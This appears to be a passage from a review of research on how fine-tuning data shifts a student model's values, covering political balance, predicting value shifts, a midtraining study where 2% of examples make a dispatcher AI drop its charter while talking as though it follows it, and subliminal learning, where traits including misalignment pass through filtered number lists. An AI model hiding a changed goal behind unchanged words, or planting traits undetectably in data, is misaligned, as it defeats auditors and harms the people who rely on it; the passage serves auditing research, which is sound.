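Students moved towards the larger group on questions outside the training data, but less than on the questions they had trained on. This effect levelled off once one group supplied about 70% of the answers. A developer who reduces one group's share from 95% to 75% may therefore see little change on new questions.

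Two other students stayed close to where they started after training on balanced economic data. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) measured how much closer GPT-4.1's answers to 1,506 survey questions were to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. The difference was 0.047 before training, and 0.034 and 0.046 after training on two balanced datasets. Students trained on left-leaning data moved on topics such as gun policy and family life, even when the data was about music. The new questions should therefore cover more than the topics in the data.

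Balanced data can still change a student, as it did when Liu and colleagues used it to undo existing preferences. If an untrained student favours more visas 70% of the time, balanced data might pull it down to 50%, which would look like a shift against visas. Training the same student on another version of the dataset, with all the visa answers removed, would show how often it favours more visas without them.

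### Predicting the change without training

Training so many students takes a lot of computing power, so researchers have tried to predict the changes from the data alone. In 2026, one team did this for 265 values, using almost 44,000 requests that each set two values against each other, like those of Zhang and colleagues. For every example i in a dataset, they compared the answer in the data, y_i, with the answer the student would have given by itself, ŷ_i. The predicted push towards a value is roughly

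push = average of (r(y_i) − r(ŷ_i)) · u,

where r turns an answer into a list of numbers and u is the direction in which those numbers move when a text expresses the value. A positive result means that the data expresses the value more than the student already does. For preference pairs, the rejected answer takes the place of ŷ_i.

The team tried three sources for these numbers: the student's internal activations, the gradients of its training loss (which show how an example would change those activations), and a separate text embedding model. They ranked the values by predicted push and compared the ranking with the changes after real training. Most correlations were positive. Activations worked better for DPO and embeddings for supervised fine-tuning.

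One dataset of buggy code lowered several safety-related values. The activations predicted this moderately well, but the embeddings did not, probably because the text looked like ordinary programming help. An auditor who reads only the text could miss it too.

Refusals complicate all of these results. For some values, such as respect for intellectual property, the scoring guide's best answers were mostly refusals. The team calculated the share of each value's top-rated sample answers that refused the request, then compared these shares with how twelve leading models ranked the values. The correlation was strongly positive for Claude models and strongly negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. A model's ranking of the 265 values may therefore depend largely on how readily it refuses.

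The team then rewrote the requests and the scoring guide to avoid refusals. Changes in values still tended to correlate with refusal scores, though less strongly, so a more general caution may connect these values. In a three-version test, the developer should report refusals separately and compare values on the questions every student answered. Otherwise, a student that has only learned to refuse less could seem to have dozens of changed values.

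The prediction can also get the direction wrong. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones, yet a student trained on them became less safe. Even the chosen answers were much less safe than what the student would have written anyway. The researchers call their results somewhat inconclusive and suspect their approximations were too simple.

They also found that predictions from 1% of a dataset were similar to those from the whole. Using such a small sample is convenient when examples throughout the dataset have a similar influence, but it could be misleading when only a few examples favor one side.

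### When 2% of the examples decide the outcome

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* shows how much a few examples can matter. It uses an invented world where an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs. A charter tells dispatchers to share the work fairly, for example by favouring a qualified crew that has had fewer runs that year. The dispatcher could instead pick the cheapest crew.

The main student, GLM-4.5-Air, first trained on synthetic documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. It then trained on 8,192 example assignments in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted either motive, following the charter or saving money. In test cases where the two motives conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher chose a cheaper crew over the one the charter required.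 A student trained on this mixture followed the charter only 13% of the time.

The two students seemed almost the same in conversation. They did about equally well on a quiz about the charter, described its rules in similar detail when explaining how they would pick a crew, and expressed similar preferences for rules over profit. Questions about principles would have missed this change, so new questions for students should include some that ask them to make decisions.

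A value profile of the data would not have given much warning either. It would show that 2% of the examples put profit first and the rest were neutral, which sounds negligible. Ceron and colleagues' stance score for the charter would be −1, the lowest possible, but it would also be −1 if only one example put profit first. A random 1% sample would contain 82 examples, and there is about a 19% chance (0.98⁸²) that none of them would put profit first.

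The 164 examples probably had so much influence because the other 8,028 gave the student no reason to prefer either motive. Something similar could happen in an ordinary dataset if only a few dozen answers touch on immigration and they all lean the same way. A developer can check for this by training another student without those answers.

### Cost, choice of student and missing questions

The full test is expensive because three versions of the data, three random seeds and two student models require 18 training runs, before any extra controls. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* trained only one model for most of its conditions because repeating the runs would have cost too much.

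A small student takes less compute to train, but it may not learn what a larger one would. The next table shows how often different students followed the charter after training on examples that fitted both motives.

| Student | After documents about the charter | After unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 12% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75% | 43% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 90% | 37% |

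The two larger models were trained on more documents than the others, so size may not explain every difference. But a developer who tested only the 4-billion-parameter model would have concluded that the documents had almost no effect. The match between generator and student also matters. Granite 4.1 8B picked up Tang and Yen's harm-accepting and harm-avoiding tendencies from Qwen generators, but showed little difference when the generators were Mistral models. The safest choice is therefore to test the model the developer plans to train, or one as close to it as the budget allows.

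A test, like a fixed list of values, misses whatever nobody thought to include. Animal welfare isn't among Bhatia and colleagues' 11 topics, so a student could have learned to disregard animals without its scores changing. Adding open-ended tasks and comparing the students' answers without a fixed list of values would reduce this risk, but not remove it.

Students with the same score may also differ in how firmly they hold their positions. Liu and colleagues compared students that all sided about equally with Democrats and Republicans after two stages of training. They told each student to ignore earlier instructions and choose the answer of the party it agreed with slightly less. Students that had been neutral since the first stage switched 58% of the answers that had matched the other party, compared with 7% for those that started out leaning Republican and 5% for those that started out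 leaning Democratic.

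## When word and number frequencies carry a preference

A student model can pick up a trait of its generator from data unrelated to that trait, as in the *Imprinting* experiments with academic answers. Researchers call this subliminal learning, and it makes the generator's values especially hard to separate from its style.

### Owls and numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told a GPT-4.1 model that it loved owls and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. A filter kept only answers in a strict format, such as "285, 574, 384", so no words remained. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on these lists, without the instruction about owls.

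The student chose owls more than 60% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, compared with 12% for a student of a neutral generator, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (2026). In a later experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B named cats in 3.1% of answers before training, 2.9% after training on a neutral generator's numbers, and 91.1% after training on numbers from a generator with a hidden preference for cats. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences also passed through eight new kinds of task.

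To check whether the filter had missed some hint of owls, Cloud and colleagues read many examples themselves and had language models classify the data, but neither method reliably found the trait. They also trained students built on other models. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of a GPT-4.1 nano student but not those of a Qwen2.5 student, which should have learned something if the numbers referred to owls in a way any model could read. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

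Cloud and colleagues also proved that one small enough training step on any output of the generator moves the student towards the generator, provided that both started with the same weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). A simplified version of the argument is short. Let *d* be the change in weights that gave the generator its trait. On any input, the generator's output then differs from the student's by about J*d*, where the matrix J records how fast the output changes with each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJ*d*. The overlap between that change and *d* is

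*d* · JᵀJ*d* = ‖J*d*‖² ≥ 0.

The step therefore cannot move the student away from the generator, whether the input is about owls or numbers. The proof does not estimate how much of a trait the student will acquire over a full training run. It also applies directly only to traits the generator acquired through training, and the owl preference came from an instruction.

### Matching only the frequencies

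A list of numbers could carry a preference through the order of the numbers, their fit with the prompt, or simply how often each one appears. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested frequency by itself. They worked mostly with versions of Pythia-160M, a very small open model, and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a copy of the model to complete sentences like "My favorite animal is the" with "dog".
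2. This generator continued lists of numbers, and they counted how often each number came first in 10,000 of its answers.
3. They took answers from the original model, which had no special preference, and replaced every number with a random draw from those counts.
4. They trained a new copy on the artificial lists and measured the probability it gave to "dog" in 50 new sentences.

Each draw ignored the prompt and the other numbers, so the artificial lists kept only the generator's frequencies. The share of the effect that survived is

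retained = (p_artificial − p_control) / (p_real − p_control),

where the control student trained on the original model's own numbers. For dogs, the probabilities were 0.459 with artificial lists, 0.730 with the generator's real ones and 0.011 for the control, so the artificial lists retained 62% of the effect. Across four animals and three versions of Pythia-160M, the figure ranged from 40% to 92%. In four OLMo models with about a billion parameters, it was only 5% to 36%. The OLMo tests used a different animal and different training settings, so the type of model may not explain the whole gap.

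The student's preference depended on which numbers were common. When Tang and colleagues assigned the same frequencies to different numbers with the same number of digits, the preference fell to near the control level in five of six comparisons.

The 62% probably overstates what frequencies contribute. The generators' real answers averaged little more than one number each, while the artificial ones contained about ten, so students trained on the artificial lists saw many more sampled numbers. With one number per artificial answer, the retained share was 29% for the finished Pythia-160M, though it was about 60% for two versions saved earlier in training. Such short answers also contain almost no information in their order that could be lost. Among twelve generators that wrote longer answers, frequencies retained an average of only 11% in the finished model.

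Earlier experiments on larger chat models pointed to the opposite conclusion. Shuffling numbers across answers keeps all the numbers but destroys their order and their link to the prompt. Cloud and colleagues found that this sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, and *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for Qwen and Gemma models. Frequencies may therefore matter much less in the models that developers use.

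Even so, the Pythia result is a problem for the working test of style, which counts a feature as style if it could change without altering any position the text takes. These lists take no positions, so a number's frequency in them counts as style, yet changing that frequency made students favour dogs.

### Different preferences from the same text

In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) got a similar result without a generator. They drew numbers between 0 and 999 uniformly at random and trained Llama-3.2-1B to predict them. For each number in the lists, they estimated whether learning to predict it would push the model towards or away from naming elephants as its favourite animal. They then trained new students on the same lists but left 27% of the numbers out of the training loss, so those numbers stayed in the input but the students were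 not trained to predict them.

Leaving out the numbers that pushed hardest against elephants raised the elephant rate from 17% to 80%. Leaving out those that pushed hardest towards elephants lowered it to almost zero, and leaving out a random 27% made little difference. All these students trained on identical text, so no classifier given only the text could predict which of them would favour elephants.

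The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between versions of one model trained with different random seeds. An auditor therefore cannot compile a list of elephant numbers and search for them. The preference depends on how a particular model's weights happen to connect numbers with animals. (Long and Paulo describe this as a preliminary note and do not know why the method works.)

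A clean result from a value classifier therefore shows at most that the text expresses none of the values on the classifier's list. A student trained on the text could still learn one of them. A source classifier might detect the unusual frequencies, but its output would not indicate that they had anything to do with dogs.

Some researchers look for the signal by examining how models respond to the data. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested several ways of finding and removing the responsible examples or tokens. The most effective method targeted "divergence tokens", the points in the text where generators with different preferences would have written different things. Finding them requires versions of the generator with other preferences. A developer who runs the generator could create some, but would have to guess which preferences to compare. Someone who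 has only the finished dataset could not use the method.

### Is it an artifact of low-rank training?

Many of these experiments used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA keeps a model's original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α / r) B A.

The matrix B has r columns and A has r rows. The rank r limits how complex the correction can be, and α sets its size. Full fine-tuning has no such limit because it can change every weight freely.

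In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the LoRA rank when training Qwen2.5-7B. Preferences transferred most strongly at intermediate ranks, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank, and none of the preferences transferred with full fine-tuning.

The system prompt used in testing also made a large difference. One student trained under Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with that prompt, but in 12.9% with an empty one. A developer who tests a student under only one prompt could easily miss an inherited preference.

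Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for a mechanism. A steering vector is a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. They calculated one for cats as

v = average of [h(told to love cats) − h(neutral instruction)],

where h is the model's activations on a prompt. Then they changed how the generator produced its number lists. When they removed v from a generator that still had the instruction to love cats, its students acquired almost no preference for cats. When they added v to a generator without the instruction, its students did acquire one. Training had given the students a similar vector of their own, and reversing that change removed more than half of their cat-related behaviour.

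This explains how numbers can transmit a preference for cats. Adding v changes what the model writes about animals and, as a side effect, which numbers it picks. The filter removes any mention of cats but leaves the side effect, which a copy of the same model can imitate by learning v. Another model represents cats differently, so the same numbers don't lead it to the same preference. The theory also predicts which traits will transfer. Of 16 animals tested on Qwen, four had vectors that never made the model name them, and those four did not transfer. The explanation is incomplete because reversing the student's vector left some of the effect in place.

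Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning, but two later studies did.

In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, Feng (2026) chose the best learning rate for each rank and used up to a million number lists. Preferences then transferred at every rank and under full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues got transfer under full fine-tuning from only 10,000 lists, but only with plain gradient descent. AdamW, a more common method that scales the step for each weight separately, produced no transfer at any of eight learning rates. The students that acquired the preference also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

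| Study | Student models | Number lists | Transfer under full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | None |
| Blank and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B | 10,000 | None |
| Feng | Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 to 1 million | None at 10,000; close to LoRA's level near 1 million |
| Tang and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 10,000 | None with AdamW; some with plain gradient descent |

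The word "artifact" therefore seems too strong. LoRA greatly reduces the data needed to pass on a preference, but it is not essential. Feng's result is more relevant to developers because it came from a larger model and an ordinary training method, and excluded students whose writing had become incoherent.

Feng also found that a preference can be present before it shows up in a student's answers. In one run, the probability of "cat" rose steadily from the start, but the student almost never named cats for the first thousand training steps. A developer who can read a student's probabilities should check them as well as its answers.

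### Generators from another family

Using a generator unrelated to the student should reduce the risk. When Tang and colleagues used the same version of Pythia as generator and student, 97% of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points among them. When the two versions differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, the share fell to 19% and the median increase to 0.8 points. Weak transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo, so transfer does not require a shared base model.

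A preference may transfer between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes using normal-looking text to pass positive sentiment about Catholicism, the UK, Stalin and Ronald Reagan to models from other families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a related method called phantom transfer, in which a biased generator answers ordinary Alpaca instructions and filters remove any answer that mentions the subject of the bias. Prose can hint at an opinion in ways that a list of numbers can't, so a better value classifier might catch some of these cases.

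### Beyond favourite animals

Most of the traits in these experiments are simple, such as a favourite animal, tree or colour. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions. The preference transferred in seven of eight models, but the shifts were small, ranging from less than 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. A view on immigration that depends on wages, rents and fairness may be harder to transmit, especially if a trait has to fit into a single steering vector.

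The strongest evidence that broader traits can pass from a generator to its students comes from Cloud and colleagues. Their generator had learned to write insecure code and had become harmful in other ways. They had it write number lists and removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, but its students still became misaligned. They also had a misaligned generator explain its reasoning on maths problems, and kept only examples with correct answers and harmless reasoning. Its student became misaligned too, while students of well-behaved generators did not. Live Science reports that a student responded to "I've had enough of my husband" by recommending murder.

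The maths experiment is closer to normal practice than the owl experiment, since developers train student models on other models' reasoning and filter it for correct answers. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that political preferences may pass in a similar way, though their task data may have expressed some of those preferences indirectly.
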